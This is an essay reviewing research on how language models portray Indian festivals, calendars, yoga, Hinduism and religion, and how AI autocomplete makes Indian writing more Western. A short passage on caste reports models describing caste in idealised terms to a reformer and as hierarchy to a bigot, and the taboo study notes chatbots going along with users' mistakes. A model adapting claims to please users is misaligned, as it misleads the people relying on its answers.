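| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.2% | 86.7% | 66.1% | 67.2% |
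| GPT-4.1 | 79.4% | 75.7% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.2% | 71.2% | 57.6% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 58.1% | 61.7% |
| Aya 32B | 69.4% | 72.2% | 41.0% | 36.5% |
| Average | 76.9% | 76.3% | 59.8% | 59.6% |

GPT-4.1 correctly answered three-quarters of the English questions based on its own errors. If each question tested exactly the knowledge that would have prevented the error, missing knowledge would explain roughly a quarter of the mistakes in English and two-fifths in Indian languages. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that most of the misrepresentations come from failing to apply knowledge the models have.

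The conclusion is plausible, but the test is easier than it looks. The wording of a question reveals which detail matters. "Which of these dishes is typically not served at wedding feasts?" shows that one of the dishes is out of place, while a prompt for a wedding story gives no such hint. A model could also score around 15% on the English questions by guessing on the 245 that are multiple-choice or true-or-false, even if it got all the others wrong. A few questions hardly test knowledge at all, such as one that asks which of two sentences about *kolam*, a South Indian floor drawing, is a cliché.

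The questions also leave out many of the mistakes, since there were 2,925 marks but only 1,683 questions. Errors that were hard to turn into a clear question with one answer may also be the ones where models are weakest.

The scores average five attempts at each question, so a score of 76% could mean either that a model always gets the same three-quarters of the questions right or that it gets every question right about three times in four. In the second case, the model's knowledge is unreliable, and a wrong bonfire in a story might be the same kind of chance error as a wrong answer to a question.

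A better test would include, for comparison, questions about customs that the model had described correctly. If it answered 95% of those correctly, weak knowledge would be a large part of the problem after all. The table gives slight evidence of this for the two strongest commercial models. Gemini scored 8 points lower on questions about its own English mistakes than on the full set, and GPT-4.1 scored almost 4 points lower. Llama, however, scored higher on its own mistakes.

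Errors in fiction have another possible explanation, because a story need not be accurate. A writer who knows that schools have no *dhol* drummers at morning assembly might still add one for colour. The models may have learned that stories about India contain such details, in which case they were applying knowledge to the wrong task rather than lacking it.

The drop in scores from English to Indian languages is also hard to interpret, because the questions in the two groups came from different stories and one set may have been harder. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) adds that a model may do badly in Hindi because its Hindi is poor or because it can't retrieve the cultural fact in that language. It proposes also asking culture-neutral questions in both languages and subtracting one gap from the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model loses 17 points on cultural questions when it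 switches to Hindi but 20 points on neutral ones. After allowing for its weaker Hindi, the model would be slightly better at retrieving the cultural knowledge in Hindi than in English, even though the raw scores suggest the opposite.

Older evidence supports this. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models often got more facts right about India, China and Japan than about Germany or Spain, but performed poorly in Hindi and Chinese. So, at least in English, weaker factual recall for non-Western countries was not the main difference between regions. But national facts are easier than village rituals. *From Facts to Folklore* (2025) tested models in Bengali and found that they all did better on non-cultural terms than on cultural ones. Of the cultural subjects, they did best on food and religion, so models may answer a factual question about a dish correctly even though the Indian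 stories contained many errors about food.

### Other cases of knowing without using

Similar gaps appear in tasks unrelated to fiction. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) gave models a conversation with clues about the user's country, then a photograph and a question such as "What is the temperature?" If the user mentioned buying a thermometer from the French shop Fnac, for example, the model should answer in Celsius. They covered ten countries and used fairly recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4.

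When asked directly, the best models named the user's country about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two, but they chose the right unit much less often. Instructing the larger models to work out the user's background before answering closed most of the gap, because the extra step made them use information they already had. Units are much simpler than rituals, so this result is clearer but less certain to apply to rituals.

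In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026), a model picked the right meaning of a culturally specific item from several options but then mistranslated the item in a sentence. Several models translated better when they first listed and explained such items, then used that list as a reference while translating.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, report a much larger gap for taboos in 77 countries and territories. A direct question might be whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat, which suggests that his wife is unfaithful. The indirect version hides the taboo in an ordinary request, such as this invented one, "Help me write a card to go with the green hat I bought for my Chinese father-in-law." GPT-4o-mini answered 76.1% of the direct questions in English correctly but gave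 unsafe replies to 71.4% of the indirect requests. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 70.9% and 87.0%.

Gemini's result is striking because the same model wrote the most relatable and least error-prone stories for *TALES*. The two tests evidently measure different things. A story goes wrong when the model adds a false detail, whereas He and colleagues penalised models for not correcting a user who had already made the mistake. Chatbots tend to help with what people ask for. The direct questions also had yes-or-no answers, so 70.9% is less impressive than it sounds, and some of the taboos came from travel blogs. The gap is real, but its size depends on how much one thinks a chatbot should correct its users.

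Answer length may cause some of these errors. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 small models five factual questions about a topic, first separately and then combined into one. Almost every model did worse on the combined question. Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth, and a run of wrong answers made another more likely. The topics came from across Wikipedia, so the problem is not limited to festivals or India.

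*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) also found that longer answers were less accurate, but for a different reason. Earlier errors had only a weak and brief effect on what followed. Accuracy fell mainly because models ran out of facts they knew well and continued with facts they knew less well. A thousand-word story with 70 cultural items could easily exhaust what a model knows about a small town in Odisha. If so, some of the errors in *TALES* come from limited knowledge after all. Checking whether the marked errors cluster towards the ends of the stories would help decide between the two explanations.

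If a model has the relevant knowledge but didn't use it, a chatbot user can catch the error by asking a follow-up question, such as "When do people light the Sankranthi bonfire?" If the model lacks that knowledge, it will get the follow-up wrong too. *TALES* suggests that the follow-up would work about three times in four in English and less often in Telugu.

### When is the festival?

Dates are a good test of factual answers because an almanac can settle most disputes, but they are harder than they look because festivals follow different calendars. Sankranthi follows the sun and falls in mid-January. The Islamic year has twelve lunar months and is about 11 days shorter than the solar year, so Ramadan moves through the seasons. Diwali and the Lunar New Year follow lunisolar calendars, which use lunar months but add an extra one every two or three years to stay in season. A model that has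 memorised the date of Diwali for 2024 can't get the date for 2027 by adding a fixed number of days.

*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on converting dates between the Gregorian calendar and the Chinese, Islamic, Hebrew, Persian and Shaka (Indian national) calendars. In a typical question, the model is given today's date and must work out when a festival will fall in a few years. The 37,380 questions started from dates between 1960 and 2060. The models averaged 34.5% accuracy.

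Even that score overstates how well the models did, because every yes-or-no question had "yes" as the right answer, and models scored about 19 points higher on those than on questions that asked for a date. Accuracy dropped sharply for future dates, which people need when they book flights home for a festival. Most models did somewhat better on festivals than on ordinary dates, probably because festival dates appear often in their training text.

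The researchers then compared ways of getting better answers. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 59.29%. GPT-4o with web search scored 43.69%, barely better than without it. The problem was in converting the date. When GPT-4o instead wrote a short program to look up the date in a calendar table, a technique that had been ordinary for decades, it scored 95.31%.

Tests using the Japanese calendar separate the same skills more finely. The calendar's year count restarts with each emperor, so 2019 was Heisei 31 until the end of April and Reiwa 1 from May. In *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 converted years almost perfectly. The models had more trouble adding ten years to a date when an era ended in between, and they recalled famous people's birth years better in the Gregorian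 calendar than in the Japanese one. A model that knows a birth year and can convert years could work out the Japanese version, but, as with the stories, models don't always combine what they know.

Some religious dates vary by place. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026), a question-answering system for Islam, uses a rule-based calendar tool for dates instead of the language model. Its answers still include a warning that local moon sightings can shift a date by a day. A chatbot that gives one date for Eid without that warning may be right for Riyadh but a day off for Karachi.

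None of these tests includes Diwali. *SPAN* has no Hindu festivals, and its Shaka calendar follows the sun, so a good score on that calendar is little evidence that a model can date the new moon of Kartik, when Diwali falls. *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, a test of date reasoning from November 2026, leaves out non-Gregorian calendars and floating holidays. Current chatbots that can run a program or consult a reliable calendar should do much better than GPT-4o did alone, but nobody seems to have published a test of this for Hindu festivals.

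It also appears that no one has repeated *TALES* with the models of late 2026. The closest substitute is the regional test by Madhusudan and colleagues, in which most answers from newer models such as GPT-5.2 were at least partly correct. Those answers were only a sentence long, so we can't tell from them whether the same models would still make errors such as putting a pool in the middle of Bathukamma when asked for a story.

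## Yoga and Hindu teaching in chatbot answers

Unlike the date of a festival, the definition of yoga can't be settled by looking it up. Someone who asks about yoga may have in mind a gym class, a school of philosophy or a form of devotion, and people who have studied it for decades disagree about how the three are related. A chatbot that answers in one paragraph can therefore take a side in that disagreement without the reader noticing.

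### What the word covers

| Strand | Where it comes from | What yoga means there |
|---|---|---|
| Patanjali's eight limbs | The *Yoga Sutras*, perhaps around 400 CE | Stilling the mind through ethical conduct and stages of meditation |
| The paths of the Bhagavad Gita | Part of the Hindu epic *Mahabharata*, about 2,000 years old | Acting without attachment to the results, seeking knowledge, and devotion to Krishna |
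| Hatha yoga | Texts from about the eleventh century onwards | Postures, breath control and other physical techniques that lead to liberation |
| Buddhist and Jain practice | Buddhist and Jain texts, some as old as the *Yoga Sutras* | Meditation and conduct that lead to awakening or liberation |
| Posture-based exercise | India, Europe and the United States from the late nineteenth century | Sequences of postures, usually in a class |

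Patanjali's eight limbs of yoga are restraint towards others, personal observances, posture, breath control, withdrawal of the senses, concentration, meditation and absorption. He says little about posture except that it should be steady and comfortable. In the Bhagavad Gita, the god Krishna advises Arjuna, a warrior who does not want to fight his own relatives. A person can follow the kinds of yoga it teaches without practising postures. Hindu and Buddhist strands of yoga have also mixed. The *Amritasiddhi*, one of the earliest texts to teach hatha techniques, comes from a Buddhist setting, although most later hatha texts are Hindu.

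### Who owns yoga?

The best-known dispute began in 2008, when the Hindu American Foundation, an American advocacy group, noticed that the magazine *Yoga Journal* avoided the word "Hinduism". The Foundation's Sheetal Shah told NPR's Margot Adler that the group phoned to ask why and heard that the word had "a lot of baggage". The Foundation responded with a campaign called "Take Back Yoga: Bringing to Light Yoga's Hindu Roots". A HuffPost article defending the campaign concedes that the words "Take Back Yoga" may mislead people into thinking that the Foundation claims to own yoga. The Foundation wants Hinduism to get credit and says that yoga is for everyone.

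The Foundation argues partly from history. Its launch text in Hinduism Today points out that some postures are named after Hindu gods and that yoga shares the Hindu goal of *moksha*, or liberation from rebirth. The Immanent Frame's *Whose Yoga?* (2012) quotes Adler's report, in which Shah adds that modern classes have lost yoga's teaching on truthfulness, nonviolence and purity. One of the Foundation's staff gave a more personal reason in Beliefnet, writing that American schoolchildren learn from textbooks that Hinduism consists of caste, cow worship and karma, and hear less about yoga, which their classmates' parents admire.

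Shah believes that Americans associate yoga with purity and serenity, but Hinduism with colourful ritual and many-headed gods. A model trained on American writing could easily repeat this contrast by describing yoga in calm terms and Hinduism as exotic, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Mark Singleton argues in *Yoga Body* (2010) that the yoga most people practise today owes more to modern Indian nationalism, European bodybuilding and women's gymnastics than to any ancient Indian tradition. A college website's summary of the book says that the routines came from Europe and America "rather than from Indian tradition". The summary leaves out Indian nationalism and changes "more than" to "rather than", so language models are not the only source of oversimplified accounts of this history.

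The writer Meera Nanda made a similar argument in the Indian magazine *Open*. Nanda wrote that Hindu texts contain few postures and that Tirumalai Krishnamacharya, who taught several of the people who later made yoga popular abroad, borrowed most of his from European gymnastics. The Foundation replied in *The Audacity of Ignorance*, also in *Open*, that separating yoga from its Hindu roots was "ahistorical, at best". The number of postures depends on when the text was written. The best-known hatha manual, from the fifteenth century, teaches 15, while a seventeenth-century text names 84.

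In *Selling Yoga* (2014), the religion scholar Andrea Jain rejects the search for a single essence of yoga. She argues that yoga has always changed with its surroundings and that a modern class can have religious meaning for the people in it, even though they buy it as a product. Some conservative Christians agree with the Foundation that yoga is Hindu, and conclude that Christians should avoid it or remove the Hindu parts. Other people treat yoga only as exercise. In 2015, a California appeals court allowed public schools in Encinitas to continue their yoga lessons because the lessons were secular, but accepted that yoga can be religious in other settings.

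The two sides are partly talking about different things, since Singleton's claim is about posture routines and Shah says that yoga goes beyond "just a couple of asanas", or postures. The routines could be modern and the philosophy ancient. The deeper disagreement is about what makes a practice Hindu. Yoga is Hindu if its names, aims and most famous texts are enough to make it so, but not if a Hindu practice must have belonged to Hindus alone, because Buddhists and Jains practised yoga too.

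### Three answers to "What is yoga?"

Here is an invented answer that starts from philosophy:

> Yoga is a spiritual discipline from Hindu philosophy. The sage Patanjali described eight limbs of yoga that still the mind and lead to liberation. They range from nonviolence and truthfulness to deep meditation, and postures are only one of them.

The Foundation would probably like this answer. It leaves out Buddhists and Jains, and a reader who has just taken a yoga class will wrongly infer that Patanjali taught the postures used in the class.

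An answer that starts from modern history might read:

> The yoga taught in most studios developed in the early twentieth century, when Indian teachers combined older hatha postures with gymnastics and bodybuilding. It has little in common with the meditation described in ancient texts.

This description explains where the class came from but omits what the ancient meditation was for and that people still practise it. A Hindu who meditates every morning would not recognise their practice in it. The final sentence is also overstated, since many modern classes include breath control and some include meditation.

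The exercise answer is the most practical:

> Yoga is a gentle form of exercise that combines stretching, breathing and relaxation. Regular practice can improve flexibility and reduce stress, and classes suit people of all ages and beliefs.

This answer leaves out India and every aim of yoga except health. The words "and beliefs" also imply that the religious dispute is settled, without discussing it. Yet this may be the best answer for someone whose doctor has suggested yoga for a stiff back.

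A model could combine the frames in 56 words:

Yoga began in India as a group of disciplines that Hindus, Buddhists and Jains have used to seek liberation through meditation, ethical conduct and breath control. Most classes today teach postures, many of which teachers developed or rearranged in the twentieth century. People disagree about how much of what these classes teach comes from the older disciplines.

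This is better for a general reader, although it still leaves out the Gita's idea that doing one's duty can be yoga. The model only has to present the question as disputed, so length is not the main obstacle that it was with the eight versions of Diwali.

### Few tests of yoga or Ayurveda

Nobody appears to have published a study of which of these frames chatbots use when asked what yoga is. Screenshots are not a substitute, because the same question can produce a different answer each time. Researchers could do the study cheaply by asking several current models the question 100 times each, in English and Hindi, and having readers mark which of the five strands each answer mentions. Some researchers have tried ChatGPT as a home yoga coach, but whether beginners can follow its instructions for a pose is a separate question from how it describes yoga.

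There is more evidence on Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. Devane, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *BhashaBench V1*, collected 74,166 questions from more than 40 Indian government and professional examinations in four subjects. More than 90% are multiple-choice with at most four options, so a model that guessed would score about 25%. These are the results for the four largest models, in percent:

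| Model | Ayurveda, English | Ayurveda, Hindi | Ayurveda, all | Finance | Agriculture | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8 | 54.7 | 59.7 | 55.0 | 73.5 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.3 | 54.8 | 58.2 | 61.4 | 72.7 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.6 | 48.1 | 52.8 | 71.1 | 69.4 | 68.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 51.4 | 37.0 | 46.0 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 61.5 |

Ayurveda was the weakest subject for every model in the table except GPT-4o, which did worse in finance. Ayurveda also had the largest share of questions labelled easy, at 53%, yet GPT-4o answered only 66% of those correctly. The models did especially poorly on questions about Panchakarma, a set of cleansing treatments. However, all four models are old, and an examination for Ayurvedic practitioners tests details that few chatbot users would ask about.

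*AyurParam* (2025) presents a model built for Ayurveda. The model scored 41.12% on the English questions and 38.04% on the Hindi ones, well below GPT-4o. The paper warns that examination questions can't show whether a model gives good open-ended answers or safe advice.

In a German study, *What is the potential of ChatGPT for qualified patient information?*, six experts on complementary medicine rated ChatGPT's answers about three rheumatic diseases from 1 (least reliable) to 7. Its answers to general questions averaged at least 6.2 for each disease. Answers about Ayurveda averaged between 3.5 and 4.8, and those about herbal medicine slightly lower, between 2.8 and 4.7. Germany has its own long tradition of herbal medicine, so ChatGPT's answers were apparently weaker on complementary medicine in general rather than on Indian practices in particular. The experts' ratings for some Ayurveda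 questions ranged from 1 to 6.

In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models in Naturopathy Consultation* (2024), Mondal, Komarraju and colleagues had three naturopathy doctors rate five chatbots on 20 invented patient cases. *Ancient Wisdom, Modern Tools* (2024) tested a system that looks up spiritual discourses before answering questions about Indian philosophy. Neither study shows how an ordinary chatbot describes yoga.

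### What fifteen Hindus noticed

One of the Bangladeshi Hindus whom Das and colleagues interviewed, a 35-year-old man, thought that AI systems favoured devotional stories about gods over abstract philosophy. In his view, their answers resembled the Puranas, which are collections of such stories, and Dvaita, a school that teaches that the worshipper and God are separate. He thought they seldom resembled Advaita, or non-dualism, which teaches that the self and ultimate reality are one. He worried that readers would conclude that Hinduism is "simply polytheistic" and never learn of Brahman, the formless reality that the gods express.

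He objected that the systems flattened the differences among Hindus, not that they were wrong, since millions of Hindus do worship in this way. The same flattening affects answers about yoga, because Hindu schools read the Gita differently. In a devotional reading, the highest yoga is love of Krishna, while in an Advaita reading it is the knowledge that the self is Brahman. A chatbot that explains "the yoga of the Gita" has to follow one school or say that there are several.

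His impression could be wrong about general chatbots. He had used one made for the Gita, which its developers may have instructed to sound devotional. Many English introductions to Hinduism give Advaita a prominent place, so a model that learned from them might favor Advaita instead. Counting how often answers mention each school would settle this, but the interviews include no such count.

A 27-year-old woman objected that AI presents one meaning of a Sanskrit word as definitive. For example, a chatbot or a teacher could tell a beginner that "yoga" means "union", but the traditional commentary on Patanjali explains it as concentration, which suits a text about stilling the mind.

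The answer that caste rests on "qualities and duties" may have a similar origin. In the Gita, Krishna says that he created the four classes according to people's qualities and actions. The answer would be reasonable as an account of that verse, but the man who received it had also asked about caste, not just the scriptural classes. Some participants found that rewording the prompt made the systems treat caste as determined by birth instead. A model that adapts to the user in this way can describe caste in idealised terms to a reformer and as the old hierarchy to a bigot.

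ChatGPT made a simpler mistake when a woman asked about the Bengali saint Ramthakur and it answered about the god Rama. The names are similar, and Rama is far better known. This is a single case with an unknown version of ChatGPT, and a current chatbot that searches the web might well get it right.

The participants also described benefits. A 52-year-old woman who knew little about scripture said she asks for verses that fit her problems, such as stress at the office, and called the tools "kind of like a bridge". A 29-year-old man said that generated images could help people picture their chosen deity during *dhyana* (meditation), the seventh of Patanjali's limbs. Another woman found AI-illustrated stories from scripture easier to remember.

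Several participants objected to systems that speak as a god. One man used to laugh with friends at false quotations from the Gita, which they called "Instagram Gita". When a realistic video showed Krishna saying such things, laughing felt to him like mocking the deity. Das and colleagues recommend that developers avoid first-person divine speech and identify the tradition each answer follows.

The interviews suggest what a larger test should look for, but not how often these faults occur. Das and colleagues found the ten men and five women partly through their own networks and Facebook groups, and say the findings are not meant to generalise. Hindus in Chennai or Leicester might object to different things. Most of the specific complaints come from one person each, and the paper doesn't give the model versions.

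### When models leave religion out

The people in these interviews had asked about religion, but Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested whether models mention it when the user does not. Their paper, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, introduces the AllFaith benchmark of 150 questions, such as "How to practice forgiveness?" and "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" They asked 27 models each question once, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers and gave full marks to any that referred to a religious idea, practice or leader.

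The average score was 0.084, meaning about 8 in 100 answers mentioned religion at all. Most models scored close to 0.1, but Grok 4.20 mentioned religion noticeably more often.

Wingate and colleagues surveyed 1,125 Americans, who each rated ten questions from 1 to 5 on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion. The average rating was about 3, or "maybe", and even non-religious people gave moderate ratings. Across the full pool of 343 questions, the correlation between people's expectations and the models' behaviour was only 0.257, where 1 would mean that models mentioned religion most where people most expected it.

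The 8% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary conversations. From a pool of 343 questions, Wingate and colleagues chose the 150 that showed the greatest mismatch between people and models. A language model had earlier selected many of the questions from real chats, using the criterion that a good answer should include religion. This selection guaranteed some gap and affected its size.

The survey also asked about a conversation "between two ordinary people", and someone might expect a neighbour to mention God without wanting a chatbot to do so. One question was "How old is the universe?" GPT-5.4 answered 13.8 billion years. The paper presents the lack of creation stories as an omission, but many religious people would surely accept that number.

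The paper has no settled rule for what counts as religion, which matters for yoga. It lists meditation as a religious practice in one place but elsewhere criticizes models for suggesting meditation instead of prayer. The judge's instructions mention prayer but not meditation. If a model recommends yoga to a grieving user, whether it has mentioned religion depends on who is right in the dispute over yoga's ownership. The paper also contradicts itself about grief, placing it among the highest-scoring topics in one section and the lowest-scoring in another, so its claim that models reserve religion for abstract questions needs checking.

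AllFaith provides little evidence about Hindus. Apart from those taken from real chats, its questions came from Latter-day Saint, Protestant, Catholic and Jewish contributors, and none came from Hindu, Muslim or Buddhist contributors. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) names the four universities behind it, all of them religious. This may explain why the paper treats silence about religion as a fault, but it is no reason to dismiss the result.

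Leaving a religion out of an answer is also different from being hostile to it. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) told 20 models that a user had always belonged to one religion and now felt drawn to another. They covered every ordered pair of 14 religious identities, which made 182 prompts per model, and GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). On average, models were more encouraging about joining Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs than about leaving them. The reverse was true for atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses.

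So models that rarely bring up religion do not generally nudge people towards unbelief. Israelsen and colleagues decline to call the differences bias, because religions differ in how they treat newcomers and what they demand of members. Such answers are hard to judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, called a move from Hinduism to the Bahá'í Faith "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past". Some Hindus would find that generous, but others would take it to mean that their religion is an earlier stage of someone else's.

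### Religious opinion in Asia

Shankar, Vedanta and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested whether models reproduce what people in Asia think about religion. They used Pew Research Center surveys from 12 countries and territories, including India, Sri Lanka, Thailand and Japan. For each multiple-choice question, they compared the probability a model assigned to each option with the share of respondents who chose it.

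Their representativeness score is based on how much of the model's probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to match people's answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people call religion very important, 15% somewhat important and 5% unimportant, while the model's probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. To match the people, 15 percentage points must move up one step and 5 must move up two, for a total of 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.25. Dividing by the two steps between the ends of the scale gives 0.125, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.875, or 87.5%.

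By this measure, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.2% on non-religious questions and 90.2% on religious ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6% and 89.9%. Shankar and colleagues conclude that models consistently misrepresent religious views, but their own breakdown weakens this conclusion. The non-religious scores above are the same as the scores for questions about government and politics alone. GPT-4o-mini did worse on demographic questions (88.8%) than on religious ones, and Gemini did slightly worse on the remaining non-religious questions (89.5%). The researchers' two primary measures of distance hardly changed for religion.

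The researchers also counted a question as religious only if it contained the word "religion" or "religious", so a question about karma or prayer might not have been counted.

Asking in a local language sometimes helped. When prompts about Sri Lanka were in Sinhala instead of English, one measure of the distance between Gemma 3 12B's answers and the public's fell from 0.47 to 0.32, but another fell only from 0.49 to 0.47. In a separate test on Indian identities, GPT-4o-mini tended to treat negative descriptions of Shia and Sunni Muslims, Jains and Parsis as more plausible than positive ones, while it favoured positive descriptions of Hindus and Sikhs. A model can therefore favour India's majority religion over some of its minorities, which a comparison of "Western" with "Indian" would miss.

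Like the value maps, these tests concern opinions, not descriptions of practices.

### Should the default be secular?

A chatbot usually doesn't know the user's religion, and advice to pray may be unwelcome to an atheist who has just lost a parent. Anyone who wants religious advice can ask for it. Wingate and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably worry about seeming to preach. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), a study of financial advice, describes religious framing as a problem in settings that should stay neutral.

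Religious minorities have another reason to prefer that models not mention religion. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* cites research in which models drew disproportionately on Abrahamic religions when answering moral dilemmas. In another experiment it cites, models staged debates between followers of four religions, including Hinduism, and the Christian won disproportionately often. If developers simply trained models to mention religion more, a Hindu who asked how to deal with guilt might hear about confession and repentance.

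The argument against a secular default is that it also rests on an assumption about the user. Suggesting a therapist would seem strange in some families, where people would first go to a priest or an aunt. Leaving out religion can also mean omitting something urgent. If someone in Pune writes, "My father died this morning. What do I need to do?", a list with a death certificate, a bank and a grief counsellor would miss the cremation, which many Hindu families hold within a day, and the rites of the following days.

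The model could avoid this without guessing the family's religion by adding, "If your family follows particular funeral rites, tell me which and I can help with those." Wingate and colleagues similarly suggest asking whether the user wants a religious perspective or offering it as one option among several. The extra sentence seems worth including for serious questions, though it would be tiresome in an answer about the age of the universe.

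All of this concerns advice, but when a user asks what a practice is, a model can report a belief without endorsing it, as in "Many Hindus light lamps so that Lakshmi will visit." Regardless of the user's beliefs, an explanation of yoga needs to mention moksha, but a list of three stretches for a stiff back doesn't.

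## What happens when people describe their own festivals with AI help

Models also shape accounts of festivals that people write themselves. Email programs and web browsers now offer to finish a sentence, and the writer presses a key to accept. An Indian writing about Diwali knows the festival and can reject any suggestion that sounds wrong. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) tested whether suggestions change what such writers say anyway.

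### Four tasks with autocomplete

Sixty Indians and 58 Americans joined the study through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone had spent their whole life in one country. Each person wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words each. Three were about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks off.

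OpenAI's GPT-4o made suggestions to 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, while the other 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote alone. When a writer paused for a tenth of a second, the program requested a suggestion of up to ten words, which appeared in grey. The writer could press Tab to accept it. GPT-4o received the topic and the text so far, but no information about the writer.

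GPT-4o's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. For food it was pizza or sushi, and for public figures it was almost always someone Western. For festivals, at least, the suggestion changed once the writer's text hinted at a different one. In one essay, the writer typed "Di" and GPT-4o completed the word as "Diwali".

Writers accepted 12% of the 12,015 suggestions they saw, but the accepted words made up 53% of the average Indian text and 42% of the average American one.

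### How alike the essays became

To compare the essays, Agarwal and colleagues used an OpenAI program that turns a text into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meaning and wording get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists match. It treats each list as an arrow, multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds up the results and divides the total by both arrows' lengths. For the invented lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

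The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 when both people wrote alone and 0.54 when both had AI suggestions. This increase is a little under half the typical spread in similarity between pairs. Essays from the same country also became more alike. The paper's significance test overstates the certainty of these results because it treats thousands of pairs as independent when only 118 people wrote the essays.

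The researchers then trained a classifier, a simple statistical formula that weighs the numbers in an embedding to predict whether an Indian or an American wrote the text. On essays held back from training, it was right for 90.6% of unaided essays and 83.5% of aided ones, so most aided essays still showed where their writer came from.

For the emails alone, the classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% without AI help to 60% with it, barely better than the 55% it would have scored by always guessing "Indian". A request for leave seldom mentions gods or dishes, so the drop suggests that the model changed people's style as well as their subject matter. But the email classifier had only 65 aided texts for both training and testing. Emails are also easy to make alike, since GPT-4o kept suggesting stock phrases such as "finds you well" to everyone.

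### Who moved towards whom

Cosine similarity can show that Indian and American essays became more alike, but not which group's writing changed. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared the essays each group wrote with AI suggestions to those the other group wrote without them. With suggestions, Indians' writing moved 0.22 standard deviations towards unaided American writing, while Americans' writing moved 0.12 towards unaided Indian writing. The researchers conclude that the suggestions pushed Indians towards American styles more than the reverse.

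This evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies. Both effects are small, and the researchers report no test of whether the difference between them is larger than chance would produce. GPT-4o also wrote more of the Indian texts, so those would have moved further even if the model pulled everyone's writing equally towards its own bland style. The researchers acknowledge this difference in use but argue against correcting for it, because people who rely more on suggestions are more exposed to the harm.

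Another possibility is that the model simply corrected the Indians' English. The researchers counted errors with a grammar checker, after turning off its spelling rules because they flagged Indian names. Errors fell by similar amounts in both countries, and the fall was statistically significant only for the Americans, so grammar is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But a rule-based checker misses a lot. One unaided writer says "I used to worship goddess Laxmi" about something the family evidently still does, which is common usage in Indian English. Replacing the phrase would make the essay more American, but the checker would count no fewer errors.

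### Two accounts of Diwali

The paper prints two Diwali essays side by side, one written without AI help and one with it. In the first, the writer worships Lakshmi with the family, sets off crackers, eats sweets for at least four days, lights earthen lamps and worships cows. In the second, the writer likes the lights and sweets, cleans or paints the house to welcome prosperity, lights diyas, sets off fireworks, puts on new clothes and exchanges gifts. The second essay doesn't mention a god, and it ends with happiness and warmth.

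The second essay resembles the chatbot answers discussed earlier, even though a person who celebrates Diwali approved every word. But different people wrote the two essays, and the second writer might have left out Lakshmi anyway. The paper also overstates the contrast. It says firecrackers disappeared from the aided essays, but the example it prints mentions fireworks. It makes a similar claim about regional kinds of biryani, a rice dish, but the aided biryani essay names the Hyderabadi version. The person who wrote about biryani without AI help calls nutmeg "exotic", so not every exoticising word came from the model.

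The AI suggestions barely changed which festival people chose. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions (12.5%) chose Christmas, compared with five of the 36 who had them (13.9%). With suggestions, the number of essays about sushi rose from zero to three, and the share of Indians who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54% to 44%. With groups this small, those differences could easily be due to chance.

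AI suggestions cut the average time per task from 278 seconds to 180 for Indians and from 232 to 161 for Americans. Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians had to edit the suggestions in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. That gap is smaller than its margin of error. The researchers found it significant only because they treated 100 random resamples of the same data as new evidence.

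Writing fifty words for a stranger on a research website is also an unusual way to describe a festival. Someone writing to a cousin would include different details, and an assistant built into an email program might have access to earlier messages that show where the writer lives. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the experiment compared only India with the United States.

### The same tasks again

In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) gave the tasks to 115 Indians and added Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian users. Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali first, but it described festivals as "vibrant", offered phrases such as "fill my heart with joy", and proposed a barbecue when one participant chose India's Independence Day. It also wrote "naan bread" and "namaz prayers", where the second word helps only readers who don't know that naan is a bread and namaz a prayer.

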